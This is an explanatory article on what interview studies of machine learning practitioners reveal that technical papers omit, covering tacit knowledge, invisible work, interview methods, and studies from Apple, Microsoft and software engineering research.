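# What interviews with machine learning practitioners reveal that technical papers leave out

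## What machine learning papers leave out, and how interviews try to recover it

Machine learning programs learn their behaviour, such as telling a cough from a spoken word, from examples rather than from rules that people write out. A procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions or billions of them, until the model's answers on a collection of examples, the dataset, are close enough to the right ones. Practitioners build, train, test or run these systems as their job, in companies, public bodies or universities. Over roughly the past decade, researchers in software engineering and in human-computer interaction (the study of how people and computers work together) have interviewed practitioners about their work and learned a good deal that machine learning papers leave out.

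Those publications are mostly technical papers, meaning conference or journal articles whose main contribution is a method, a model, a dataset or a benchmark result. A benchmark is a fixed test that lets different groups compare scores. The authors typically state the problem, set out the method in equations, describe the data and give a table in which the new method beats older ones. Many papers also include an ablation study, in which the authors remove one component at a time to see how much each contributed. A careful reader learns the final method and its score.

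Machine learning papers rarely describe the attempts that failed, or the work of tuning settings by hand, such as the learning rate (how much the model's numbers change at each step of training). A paper may describe a week spent correcting mislabelled examples with the single word "cleaned". Practitioners also bargain for computing time and for room in the finished product. *Model Compression in Practice* (Hohman, Kery and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews at Apple that this bargaining can go on until late in development. Experienced practitioners also have rules of thumb about what to try next, which hardly anyone considers a publishable result.

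### Why authors leave things out

For *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) interviewed machine learning researchers to learn why they write so little about the limitations of their own work, meaning drawbacks in its design or execution that may affect the findings. The team advertised on Twitter, received 100 replies, and kept the people who had both written and reviewed at least one peer-reviewed paper. It then grouped them by experience and location and drew 20 at random from the groups. Each of the 20 brought one of their own papers, which the interviewer had read beforehand, and looked for its limitations as though it had not yet been published. The team also interviewed six researchers from neighbouring fields, such as psychology and research ethics, and surveyed four more machine learning researchers online.

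Over half of the participants raised the fear that admitting limitations makes rejection more likely. One said that reviewers reject papers for mentioning too few limitations and also for mentioning too many, so this researcher would disclose a few and leave out others to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another stopped at three or four per paper, partly for the same reason. Two junior researchers said their advisers had told them they were listing too many. Reviewers also value methods that work everywhere, and several participants admitted to playing down or omitting the settings where theirs did not work. One said, "you want to overemphasize your generalizability". Another participant knew of limitations that could cause harm in society but left them out because other people's papers never mentioned such things.

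Authors left material out partly because of page limits and partly through editorial judgement. One author, who had tested a model only on Western music, could have written two more pages on what that meant for other cultures but decided that this would probably waste the audience's time. Failed experiments are also less likely to be reported because conferences favour positive results. A participant interviewed by Smith and colleagues often wished, when reading papers, that other groups would describe their failed experiments, if only to know what not to do.

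This is evidence of what authors fear, but the team did not check whether reviewers actually punish candour. It also acknowledged that people who volunteer for a study of limitations may care about them more than most, and 22 of the 30 participants were in the United States. The volunteering, however, strengthens the case. If researchers who are interested in limitations trim them to please reviewers, less interested researchers are unlikely to disclose more. The same incentives plausibly discourage researchers from reporting abandoned runs and hand tuning, which look even less like achievements, though the study did not draw this conclusion.

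### Know-how that resists writing down

Even an honest author with unlimited pages would leave something out. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces the concept of tacit knowledge to this line. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. In an interview, people can describe what they simply never got round to writing, but they may not be able to describe what cannot be written.

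The sociologist Harry Collins made the idea concrete by studying lasers. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was looking for a master's thesis topic in 1970 when he found a group at the University of Essex trying to copy a new type of laser, the TEA laser. It is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, and a Canadian defence laboratory had announced it that year. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) considers the laser convenient to study because a copy either worked or did not.

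Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded did so by visiting and telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or by hiring someone who had worked there. Even with this help, they often failed at first. One British group built what its members thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

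Some omissions are deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough for others to do it too. Hosts were subtler with visitors, answering every question but volunteering nothing; one scientist claimed to have told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". People admitted this to Collins only when he pressed them on technical detail. The motive was rivalry between laboratories, since he found no sign of commercial or military secrecy about the laser's design in Britain. Companies that train models also have a commercial motive. Even as Apple employees, Hohman and the rest of the team could not observe everything their colleagues did because the work was too sensitive.

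More interestingly, the hosts had knowledge they were unaware of. The success of one laser depended on a property of its transformer that everyone at the time thought insignificant, and a visiting expert noticed it only because of earlier experience. The electrodes, by contrast, needed less precision than one source laboratory had suggested. It passed on equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. The builders could not have written sufficient instructions, because they did not yet know which details mattered.

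Collins held that all knowledge has a tacit component, even in the purest subjects. A pupil learning to solve equations already understands that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, although no teacher ever stated this rule, and a list of all such rules would never end. Collins (2001) later cited studies that had found tacit knowledge in the development of nuclear weapons, biological procedures and veterinary surgery.

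Collins also warned that asking people directly for the sources of their tacit knowledge treats learning a skill as if it were receiving information. Anyone who interviews practitioners has to answer this objection. Collins did interview his physicists, but he toured the laboratories with them, so he could ask about specific differences he saw between their lasers.

### Work that nobody records

Whoever repairs a mislabelled dataset could describe the work, so it needs a different name. Sociologists use the term invisible work for work that a result depends on but that goes unrecorded and unrewarded. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is inherently visible or invisible. Observers see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and what they miss depends on which indicators they choose. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on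 the Wind*, summarises three ways that work becomes invisible, drawn from their essay. Employers may treat the worker as a non-person, as happens to domestic servants. The work may fade into the background, as much of nursing does. Or people and their work may be reduced to formal or numerical indicators. A benchmark table closely fits the last description, because a score records the outcome of a month's labour but not the labour itself.

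The anthropologist Diana Forsythe brought such questions to artificial intelligence well before the present generation of systems. In fieldwork mostly published from 1989 into the 1990s, Forsythe studied the builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. These builders were themselves interviewers. Developers known as knowledge engineers questioned specialists to try to draw out what they knew, and did not always do it well. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, list pitfalls both in how these developers asked questions and in how they thought about the task.

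*Engineering Knowledge* (Forsythe, 1993) describes knowledge engineers who thought their job was simple in principle. They blamed its difficulty on the long face-to-face contact with experts, which they hoped to automate away. Forsythe saw complex work of interpretation and translation that the engineers' own account left out, and suggested that the omissions carried over into the software. Nardi reports Forsythe's observation that AI researchers also described their own work as programming or system design and regularly left out meetings, which they considered inferior to "the real work" even though nothing would have got done without them.

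People who don't think of meetings as part of their job may well not mention them in an interview. Forsythe noticed the omission by observing the work in person. Some scholars still work this way; for *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl studied several computer vision laboratories from the inside. But fieldwork takes months and needs a willing host, whereas an interview takes about an hour, and most of what researchers have since learned about machine learning practice comes from interviews.

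### How researchers make an interview study

Forsythe (1999), in *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, complained that scientists without training in fieldwork could not see the skill in it, and that their own attempts were likely to be superficial and unreliable. An interview study has a method, and an invented case can show its steps. Suppose that a company's engineers have published a paper on a speech recognition model. The paper gives the design, the dataset and the error rate, but does not mention that the first training run collapsed on its third night.

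The researchers begin by writing a question guide. Nearly all studies of this kind use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a prepared list of questions but can pursue what comes up. One line in the invented guide reads, "Tell me about the last training run that went wrong." It asks about a specific event because people tend to answer general questions about failures by reciting the official procedure. The engineer replies that the loss, the running measure of the model's error, "went to NaN" ("not a number", which a computer displays when its arithmetic breaks down), so the team returned to the last saved copy and halved the learning rate. The guide has no question about halving, but the interviewer asks why they chose half, and the engineer says it usually works. The interviewer asks what they do when it doesn't. "Then you look at the curve, and you can sort of tell."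 When asked whether anyone found the cause, the engineer says no, because another team had the machines from Monday.

Smith's team found participants by advertising and then drawing names at random. Researchers who need rare expertise more often use snowball sampling, in which they ask participants to name others. Our engineer joins the study because a colleague, at the end of an earlier interview, named the person everyone messages when a run fails. The Apple team started with experts it already knew, followed their suggestions, and later picked people who could fill the largest gaps. Snowball sampling may reach only a single circle of friends. Collins, who used it to locate seven British laboratories, checked whether he had missed any by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, going through research grant applications, and searching for papers that cited the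 original work. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four, and the citation search one, all of which he had already found.

The interviewers then record the conversation if the participant agrees. At Apple, one researcher asked the questions while another took notes, which came to more than 23,500 words in addition to the transcripts. Software now does much of the transcription, but it can get technical terms wrong. In the invented study, it writes that the loss "went to Nan" instead of "NaN" ("not a number"), and a researcher who knows the field has to correct it.

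Transcript coding means labelling passages of the transcripts and grouping the labels into themes. Many teams develop the labels as they read instead of fixing a list beforehand, which is called open or inductive coding. The engineer's sentences might yield "return to saved copy", "halving as habit", "judging by the curve", "cause never found" and "machines promised elsewhere". A second researcher, reading separately, may label the remark about Monday as office rivalry where the first saw only a scheduling detail, and the two then have to discuss the difference. Two members of the Apple team each went through every participant's material at least twice.

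Researchers find themes by comparing the labels from many interviews. They might group "cause never found" with another participant's story of deleting a bad batch of data without asking where it came from, under a heading such as "repair without explanation". The same passage could equally support a theme about the shortage of machines. This step depends most on the researchers' judgement, which readers can rarely check because few teams publish full transcripts. Smith and colleagues sorted the answers into a few broad categories while still interviewing, reviewed everything again at the end, and arrived at themes that included the fear of rejection.

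In most accounts, the interviews stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews seem to add nothing new. In the invented study, the sixteenth engineer also halves the learning rate because it usually works, so the researchers need no new label. The Apple team judged that it had reached saturation when participants repeated know-how already in its notes and suggested only people it had already interviewed. Smith's team reported reaching saturation before it had finished its 20 main interviews. The criterion has critics, but it explains why these studies stop at 20 or 30 interviews and not 200.

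In the invented case, the interviewer has learned in an hour about an abandoned run, a rule of thumb and a dispute over machines, none of which reached the paper, but not what the engineer sees in the curve. To learn that, the interviewer would need to have the old log open and ask the engineer to point it out, much as Collins had the lasers and Smith's team had the participants' own papers.

Hohman and colleagues, who interviewed 30 Apple specialists in fitting models onto phones and other devices, make the strongest claim for interviews. They write that interviews with practitioners are "uniquely suited" to capturing the stories, the insight into process and the "tricks-of-the-trade" that technical publications traditionally omit. Publications almost certainly omit these things, but "uniquely" is more doubtful, given how much Collins and Forsythe learned by observing people as well as questioning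 them. The claim depends on whether the tricks that practitioners describe in an interview are the ones they use at work.

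## One research community's practices in its papers, a survey and interviews

*Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues, 2024) covers academics in software engineering who use machine learning, for example to find faults in programs or to write comments for code. The team compared this community's published articles with a one-question survey and long interviews. They complained that earlier studies had almost always questioned people in industry and neglected the researchers who produce the published work. Because they labelled the articles and the researchers' answers under the same scheme and counted the same things in both, their comparison bears directly on the Apple team's claim that interviews capture what publications omit.

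### Articles, e-mails and conversations

The team searched the 2011 to 2022 proceedings of three top-ranked software engineering conferences for the phrase "machine learning" and found 1,398 articles. It dropped tutorials, short pieces and articles that only mentioned machine learning, which left 580. It then sampled 117 of these and discarded seven on closer reading. Two people independently labelled each of the remaining 110, and a third merged their labels. In a later revision, the team added 85 articles from 2023 to 2025, for a total of 195.

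The team then e-mailed 769 people who were first or last authors on the 580 articles and asked only which machine learning best practices they had used in their papers, and how often. It left "best practice" undefined so as not to steer the answers, and declined to explain the term to three recipients who asked. Fifty-eight people replied, fewer than 8%, and 47 of the replies were usable. Six of the rejected replies had nothing to do with machine learning, and two only referred the team to other papers. Respondents were terse. One kind of answer was just "SVM", the abbreviated name of a standard algorithm.

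For the interviews, the team approached 38 influential researchers among its academic contacts. Nineteen filled in a background questionnaire, and 14 of these gave interviews averaging about 49 minutes. Eleven of the 14 were professors or senior researchers in industrial laboratories, and three were final-year doctoral students. The interviewers asked what the participants considered best practice, how they taught, and what they noticed when reviewing papers. They also went through a nine-stage workflow, borrowed from a study at Microsoft, that runs from a model's requirements to its monitoring in use.

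The coders recorded only what an author or speaker stated explicitly, and they did not read the replication packages, the code and data that authors post alongside an article. A researcher who had tuned a model carefully but left the evidence only in the code would therefore count as not mentioning tuning.

### What people mention and what papers mention

The table compares the 14 interviews with the 110 earlier articles. Its first row covers hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers in a network.

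| Practice | What it means | Interviews | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Trying several values for these settings and keeping the best | 78% | 20% |
| Collecting one's own data | Gathering new examples instead of reusing an existing dataset | 64% | 12% |
| Filtering data by quality | Dropping examples that fall short of some standard | 42% | 3% |
| Unverified labels | Relying on labels (the right answers attached to examples) that nobody has checked | 42% | 5% |
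| Evaluating with human judges | Asking people whether the model's output is any good | 64% | 4% |
| Analysing the problem | Working out what the task requires before choosing a method | 92% | 1% |
| Comparing against others | Setting the results beside those of rival methods | 14% | 47% |
| Computing accuracy metrics | Scoring how often the model's answers are right | 28% | 65% |

The interview percentages are very uncertain because each interview makes up 7% of its sample, compared with 0.9% for each article. The "42%" figure, for example, represents six people. For tuning, the study gives 85% in one place instead of 78%, a difference of one interviewee. The discrepancy is larger for collecting one's own data. The table gives 64% of interviews and 12% of articles, but the text gives over two thirds and less than one third. Another version of the study gives 64% and 12% for reusing existing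 datasets, so the two pairs were probably swapped somewhere. Whichever pair is right, interviewees mentioned collecting data far more often than the articles did.

The articles gave more detail than the interviews. A quarter of the articles compared the new method with a baseline (an existing method used for comparison) that involved no machine learning, 21% with a deep learning baseline (a neural network with many layers), and 17% with an older statistical one. Three interviewees mentioned comparing with baselines but did not say which kind. The articles also distinguished several ways of turning words into numbers, which no interviewee did.

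The interviewees did, however, explain what came before the method and what went wrong. All 14 talked about understanding the requirements and the possible solutions, which appeared in 4% of the articles. Nine said that getting the right data was hard, and eight had trouble knowing how to evaluate a model or getting correct answers to test it against. The interviews included 28 techniques that appeared in none of the articles. Most were very general, such as running sanity checks, but a few were specific, such as A/B testing, in which developers give two versions of a system to different users and compare the results.

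Part of the difference comes from how finely the coders divided the material. They labelled the technique and the purpose of each practice separately. Under technique, accuracy metrics appear in 28% of interviews and 65% of articles. Under purpose, the broader category of checking how well a model does its job appears in 85% of interviews and 86% of articles. The interviewees evidently evaluate their models routinely but often don't name the metric. Tuning still differs widely under purpose, appearing in 78% of interviews and 24% of articles.

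The survey is the most useful check on that number. The practices its respondents named most often, unprompted, were tuning, deep learning and cross-validation (testing a model repeatedly on different slices of the data), each in only 20% to 30% of replies. The survey's figure for tuning is therefore close to that of the articles and far from that of the interviews, though its respondents and the interviewees belong to the same community. The most likely reason is that a person typing a line or two names whatever comes to mind, while the interviewers had 49 minutes and a script. The script includes the question "How do you parameterize your models?" and another on whether participants collect their own data, reuse existing datasets or do both. A full answer to these questions would mention tuning and data collection.

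The team recognized this difficulty with the workflow's stages, and did not compare how often they came up in interviews and articles because the interviewers had raised every stage themselves. But it did compare the techniques, which the interviewers had drawn out with the same script.

Prompting interviewees about a practice lets them say that they don't do it. Eleven of the 14 interviewees said they did not monitor models in use, and four said they did not deploy them. None of the 110 articles covered monitoring, and 2.7% covered deployment. The absence of monitoring from the articles would not by itself show that researchers don't do it.

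### What a gap in mentions can show

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that some best practices are "often mentioned, but less often followed". When they present the results, however, they rightly concede that authors may use a technique without reporting it, because the coders counted only explicit statements. This removes much of the support for the conclusion, since the study measured mentions on both sides of the comparison.

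Let *d* be the share of projects in which researchers tune their models, and *r* the share of those projects whose articles mention it. The share of articles that mention tuning is then *d* × *r*. A result of 20% could come from a community that tunes in 20% of its projects and always reports it, or from one that tunes in 80% and reports it a quarter of the time. The first community would need to tune more often, while the second would only need to report its tuning more often.

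The two figures also count different things, since an article describes one project and an interviewee draws on a career. Suppose that the articles report all tuning, and that each project independently has a one-in-five chance of involving it. A researcher with seven projects would then have a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷) of having tuned at least once. The interviewees had co-authored 151 papers at the three conferences, nearly 11 each, though some of these may not have used machine learning. The calculation is crude, because people who tune once tend to do it again and nobody asked the interviewees whether they had *ever* tuned. But it shows that figures close to 78% and 20% can arise even if the interviewees are honest and the articles leave nothing out.

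Only three of the articles had an interviewee among their authors. The interviewees are prominent researchers who spoke in about 2024, while the articles go back to 2011 and have hundreds of authors of every rank.

Participants may not always follow the practices they mentioned, either. The interviewers opened with questions about standards, asking what participants considered a best practice and which practices were a "must" in their papers. A professor may believe in tuning hyperparameters but have students who skip it the week before a deadline. When the same people spoke as reviewers, only four of the 14 mentioned mistakes in model selection, a category that includes failing to explore hyperparameters. If reviewers seldom ask about tuning, authors have less reason to do it, or to write about it when they do.

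How to read each figure in the table therefore depends on what an author gains by reporting the practice. It is hard to believe that 99% of authors never analysed their problem; they took it for granted that readers would assume so. Recruiting human judges takes time and money and makes a paper more convincing, so an author who had used them would almost certainly say so, and the 4% figure is probably close to the true rate. Authors have a reason not to mention unverified labels, because reviewers may object to them, and the researchers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed described trimming such admissions. The 5% figure is thus weak evidence that researchers check their labels. However, the six interviewees may have been talking about unverified labels as a hazard and not as something they use themselves.

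### Other counts of tuning

It is harder to predict whether a paper will report tuning. Authors have good reason to describe a careful search for the best settings, but less reason to mention an afternoon spent trying numbers. Other researchers have counted how often papers report tuning, and their results depend heavily on what they accepted as evidence.

Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, looked specifically for tuning in 56 articles published at leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022, and checked the code where the text gave no answer. Forty-one articles (73%) discussed tuning the proposed model, 31 named the procedure, 14 gave the ranges of values searched, and only four gave the best values. The share of articles that document tuning therefore ranges from 7% to 73%, depending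 on what counts as documenting it. All 56 used deep learning, which has more settings to adjust than older methods, and this may partly explain the difference from the 20% of Mojica-Hanke and colleagues.

Mojica-Hanke's team would have learned less than one might expect from reading the replication packages. Mukhtar and colleagues found tuning code in only 13.8% of the repositories that held any code. Often they found fixed values with no sign of where these had come from, and they remark that the values could simply be the last ones the researchers tried before uploading. Of the articles, 78% contained nothing about tuning the baselines. Mukhtar's team suspects that some researchers tune their own model at length and leave the baselines untuned, which would make a new method look better than it is. When a paper omits this information, readers may be unable to tell whether its main result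 holds.

Some researchers do not tune their models' settings. The *Systematic Literature Review on Application of Learning-based Approaches in Continuous Integration* (2024) covers 52 studies of continuous integration, in which programmers merge their changes often and software tests each one automatically. Ten studies kept a software library's default settings, four took their values from the literature, 11 tuned by trial and error, and 14 did not report what they had done. Keeping the defaults can be reasonable when a model needs frequent retraining, as it does in continuous integration.

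Time is another reason to skip tuning, since each candidate setting requires a new training run. Yedida, Yang and Menzies (2021), in *Old but Gold*, found that 39.4% of deep learning papers in software engineering did any tuning and 18.2% did more than trivial tuning. They also built a simple, old-fashioned neural network and tuned it automatically to predict how long a bug report would stay open. It took 90 seconds, compared with six hours for newer methods, and this speed made the tuning practical. Across this task and another, the simple network beat the best earlier results on three of five datasets, so tuning can matter more than the choice of method that a paper is about.

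The custom seems to have spread. *Easy over Hard* (2017) cites an earlier survey of software engineering papers that used topic models, which pick out the themes in a body of text. Only four of the 57 papers explored the benefits of tuning. But this evidence comes from papers, so the rise might partly reflect better reporting.

Bouthillier and Varoquaux came closer to the right comparison by asking researchers about their own papers at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. About 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers had involved tuning. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (gael-varoquaux.info) reports that almost half of the researchers who tuned did so by hand, and that the search typically took fewer than 50 training runs. Between a third and a half of those approached responded, a far higher rate than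 Mojica-Hanke's team achieved. Each answer covered a single project, so the high figure in the interviews need not come from long careers alone. However, the answers were self-reported, and they came from machine learning specialists, who may well tune more than software engineers do.

Mojica-Hanke's team could have settled more of this with its e-mails, each of which listed articles that the recipient had written. A direct question, "Did you tune the model in this one, and how?", would have let the team compare each answer with the text of the article and estimate *d* and *r* separately. The team chose an open question because it feared suggesting answers. That is a fair worry when the aim is to learn what people regard as good practice, but an open question was the wrong way to learn what they did. Even the direct question would have relied on memory, unless somebody had kept the logs of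 the training runs.

### The articles of 2023 to 2025

The team selected five newer articles a year from each of the three conferences and three leading journals, except that one conference's 2025 articles were not yet available. The newer articles differ from the older ones mainly in their use of large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can write and analyse code. Some researchers now give instructions to a ready-made model instead of training their own, and they use new techniques such as prompt engineering (working out how best to word the instructions). The team found no comparable change in how researchers collect, clean and label data, evaluate models, or deploy and monitor them.

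Five articles per venue and year are too few to reveal a gradual change, and the addition of journals makes the two periods harder to compare. The team did not repeat the interviews, so the contrasts in the table describe only the earlier period. The figure for tuning is probably the most outdated, because tuning is part of the one stage that has changed. A researcher who only prompts a finished model has no learning rate to set. The nearest equivalent to tuning is rewording the prompt until the answers improve, and an article can print the final prompt without mentioning the earlier attempts.

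## How Microsoft teams build software with machine learning, and whether other firms do the same

The nine-stage workflow that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues used in their interviews comes from Microsoft. For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), nine researchers, eight of them from Microsoft, asked the company's employees how they build machine learning into products such as the Bing search engine and the Cortana voice assistant. The paper won a best paper award at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, and later researchers adopted its stages as a common vocabulary. A shared vocabulary can make firms look more alike than they are, so it matters how the Microsoft team reached its findings and how independently later studies confirmed them.

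### Fourteen interviews, then a questionnaire

Microsoft's product teams used machine learning so differently that the researchers couldn't systematically find the right people to interview, so they used snowball sampling. They started with leaders of experienced teams such as Bing's, leaders of products in which AI was prominent, and people who ran the company's internal training. They interviewed 14 people, nine of them managers, and adapted the questions to each person's job.

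The team used the interviews to choose topics for a questionnaire, which it sent to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI. It received 551 replies, about 13%. Without the interviews, the team could have asked only about problems it already had in mind. But it could not tell from 14 interviews, mostly with managers, how common a problem was or whether newcomers saw it differently from veterans. Only 21% of the questionnaire's respondents were managers.

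Microsoft Research's *Software Engineering and AI* contains the full list of survey questions, many of which left space for free text. Respondents could describe their challenges, their "dream tool", and practices that other teams might want to know about. Two to four researchers sorted the replies to each open question into piles of similar answers, a method called card sorting, and the whole team reviewed the piles. The survey collected testimony from more people but did not check whether the 14 interviewees had been right.

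### Nine stages and a spam filter

The nine stages came from a workflow already in use at Microsoft, which resembled older schemes for data analysis, and not from the survey answers. The researchers asked respondents how many hours a week they spent on each stage. A hypothetical team building a spam filter, one of the product types on the questionnaire, would go through the stages as follows.

1. Model requirements: the team decides whether machine learning suits the problem and what kind of model to use. It also decides that hiding a real message is worse than letting spam through.
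2. Data collection: it gathers old messages, from its own service or from public collections.
3. Data cleaning: it removes garbled and duplicate messages.
4. Data labelling: people mark each message as spam or not spam.
5. Feature engineering: the team chooses what the model will take into account, such as the number of links or the age of the sender's account.
6. Model training: it runs a learning algorithm on these features and tunes the settings.
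7. Model evaluation: it tests the model on messages it kept out of training, and counts the real messages blocked and the spam missed.
8. Model deployment: it builds the model into the mail service.
9. Model monitoring: it watches the filter's results and the complaints from users.

Work rarely runs straight from the first stage to the last. During evaluation, the team may notice that the filter blocks newsletters because the labellers disagreed about whether newsletters were spam, and go back to labelling. If training gives poor results, the team may go back to choosing features. After launch, spammers change their wording until new mail no longer resembles the training messages, so the team collects new messages and starts again. If spam moves into calendar invitations, the team has to reconsider the requirements. Amershi and colleagues' workflow diagram has arrows from evaluation and monitoring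 back to every earlier stage. Ordinary software development has loops too, but in their view machine learning takes far more experimentation to reach a good model.

### Three differences from ordinary software

The team used the survey, the interviews and discussions with the company's experts to identify three ways machine learning differs from earlier kinds of software.

One difficulty is managing data. Programmers have mature tools for recording every version of a program, but not for recording versions of a dataset. Datasets rarely come with a formal description of their columns, and the columns can change several times a day. Suppose the mail service begins to record each sender's country in April. Messages from before April lack this information, so a model retrained on old and new messages may behave differently even though nobody has changed the code. As a remedy, some Microsoft employees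 described tagging each model with the data used to train it, and each dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it.

Adapting a model also takes skills that many programmers lack. A programmer can change somebody else's program by editing its code, but a trained model consists of an algorithm and the numbers it has learned, which nobody can usefully edit by hand. To turn a filter for English e-mail into one for Portuguese text messages, a team would need new labelled messages and would have to retrain or replace the model. This can take as much work and expertise as building the original.

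Finally, models are harder to separate than ordinary software modules, which engineers design so that different teams can change them without disturbing one another. Suppose a second model ranks the mail that gets past the spam filter. If the filter's team starts blocking more promotions, the ranking model receives a different mix of mail from the one it learned on, and may rank it worse even though the filter has improved. Amershi and colleagues call this entanglement. The two models' teams have to work closely together even if their code is separate.

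The team cites earlier work that had already described entanglement. The contrast the researchers draw with ordinary software rests on their own judgement, because they recruited participants through AI mailing lists and had no comparison group of ordinary programmers.

### What newcomers and veterans find hard

The team divided 308 of the respondents into three groups of about equal size by their years of experience with AI. It then ranked the problems within each group by how often respondents mentioned them, with 1 for the most frequent.

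| Problem | Least experience | Medium | Most experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, collecting, cleaning and managing data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Computing hardware | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Software support for the whole workflow | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Collaboration and working culture | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Specifying what the system should do | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Fitting AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
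| Guidance and mentoring | 5 | 21 | 18 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Updating, evaluating and deploying models | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Data problems ranked first in every experience group, probably partly because the researchers had combined four of them into one category. The most experienced respondents mentioned data 60% more often than the least experienced. The researchers attribute the other differences between groups to growing skill, which makes some problems less important, and to veterans getting harder tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but each person answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's views changed. The veterans may simply work on different products. Education also remained a problem for experienced people, who were more likely to mention the difficulty of educating others in a separate statistical analysis, probably because they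 had moved from learning to teaching.

The paper's remarks on unwritten practices mostly concern data. An engineer who gathers and processes a dataset alone can remember its unwritten details. On a larger project, this "tribal knowledge" becomes a burden, and Amershi and colleagues suggest recording it in datasheets, standard forms that describe a dataset. The questionnaire also asked whether respondents' teams had largely documented their practices in the two stages where they spent the most time. The researchers reported these answers only as part of a maturity score, averaged with five others, so the study doesn't show how much goes unwritten. The score rose with respondents' ratings of their teams' effectiveness, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.76, but the same people supplied both. The team also left the scale off a chart comparing product areas to protect confidentiality, which is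 a drawback of studying one's own employer.

### The same kind of claims, with a comparison group

In *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, Wan, Xia and colleagues also began with 14 interviews but tested the results much more rigorously. The interviewees were volunteers from three firms in Hangzhou, China: the internet company Alibaba, a maker of anti-fraud software and an outsourcing company. All had built both machine learning systems and ordinary software, but they averaged only 2.4 years' experience building machine learning systems.

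The team turned the interviews into 80 statements about how machine learning work differs from other software work. Nine other professionals reviewed the list in three focus groups, and the team dropped 49 statements that these reviewers found unclear or saw no obvious difference in. It then asked 342 people in 26 countries how far each of the remaining 31 statements applied to their own software. Of these people, 98 worked on machine learning and 244 did not, so the team could check whether the two groups answered differently.

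The two groups of respondents differed in the direction the interviewees had described on 11 of the 31 statements. On 18 they did not differ significantly, and on two they differed in the opposite direction. For example, the interviewees had said that people working on machine learning used automated testing tools less, but the machine learning respondents reported using them more, especially those who built software libraries rather than finished applications. Nearly every interviewee had stressed how different the requirements were, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on whether their requirements were uncertain. The responses also did not support the claims that test results are harder to reproduce and that there are fewer bugs in the code.

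Most of the confirmed differences were small. Wan's team measured them with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen machine learning practitioner agrees with a statement more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the other group, minus the chance of the reverse. Zero means that neither group tends to agree more, and 1 means that every machine learning practitioner agrees more strongly than everyone in the other group. The largest value, 0.45, was for needing mathematics, information theory and statistics. No other value reached 0.33, the threshold for a medium difference on the team's scale.

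The survey included only 98 machine learning practitioners, so it could have missed some modest differences. Its respondents came from 26 countries, but 74% lived in China. The team acknowledged that telling respondents the purpose of the study could have led them to exaggerate the differences, which makes the failed statements more striking. The interviewees may well have described their own work accurately, but they seem to have been less reliable about how it differed from other software work, even though all of them had done both kinds.

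Two of the three differences Microsoft reported, those about data and skills, are reasonably well supported. Machine learning respondents were more likely than others to say that the available data limited their software and that data processing was important to success. Wan and colleagues say their result on the third difference, keeping components separate, disagrees with Amershi's team, because both groups of respondents rated independence as similarly important. But machine learning practitioners could value independence as much as others do and still achieve it less often.

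The survey left out some of what came up in the interviews. One interviewee described a junior developer whose model scored 99% on a standard accuracy measure because many of the test examples had also been in the training data. Another suggested trying a method that guesses at random. If it does well, the data is suspect, and if the developer's own method does worse, the code is suspect. The questionnaire reduced this advice to a statement that higher scores mean better software, on which the two groups did not differ significantly.

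### Disputes between data scientists and software engineers

Neither questionnaire could reveal a dispute between two people on the same project. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies, and spoke to several people in each where possible. They charted who was responsible for the model, the data and the product in each organisation, and marked where the problems arose. They later sent a draft to the interviewees, and the ten who replied all broadly agreed with it.

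Disputes often began with the requirements. Thirteen organisations built the model first and a product around it later, another 13 added a model to a product they had already planned or built, and two developed both at once. When the product came first, data scientists complained that colleagues made impossible promises. One project manager wanted to claim that a model had no false positives. A spam filter that blocks nothing has no false positives, but it is useless. When the model came first, data scientists often received some data and a vague goal, and neglected how the product would look and work. The two organisations that worked in parallel reported fewer problems.

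Participants complained most often about training data. The people who built the model seldom owned the data, and in almost every project they were unhappy with its quality or quantity. One participant received a spreadsheet of 50 rows to build a model from. Another was using a shared database whose rows could have 10,000 columns, because other teams kept adding more. A third could not get help from the team that ran the company's data warehouse, because nobody could show how the project would affect profits.

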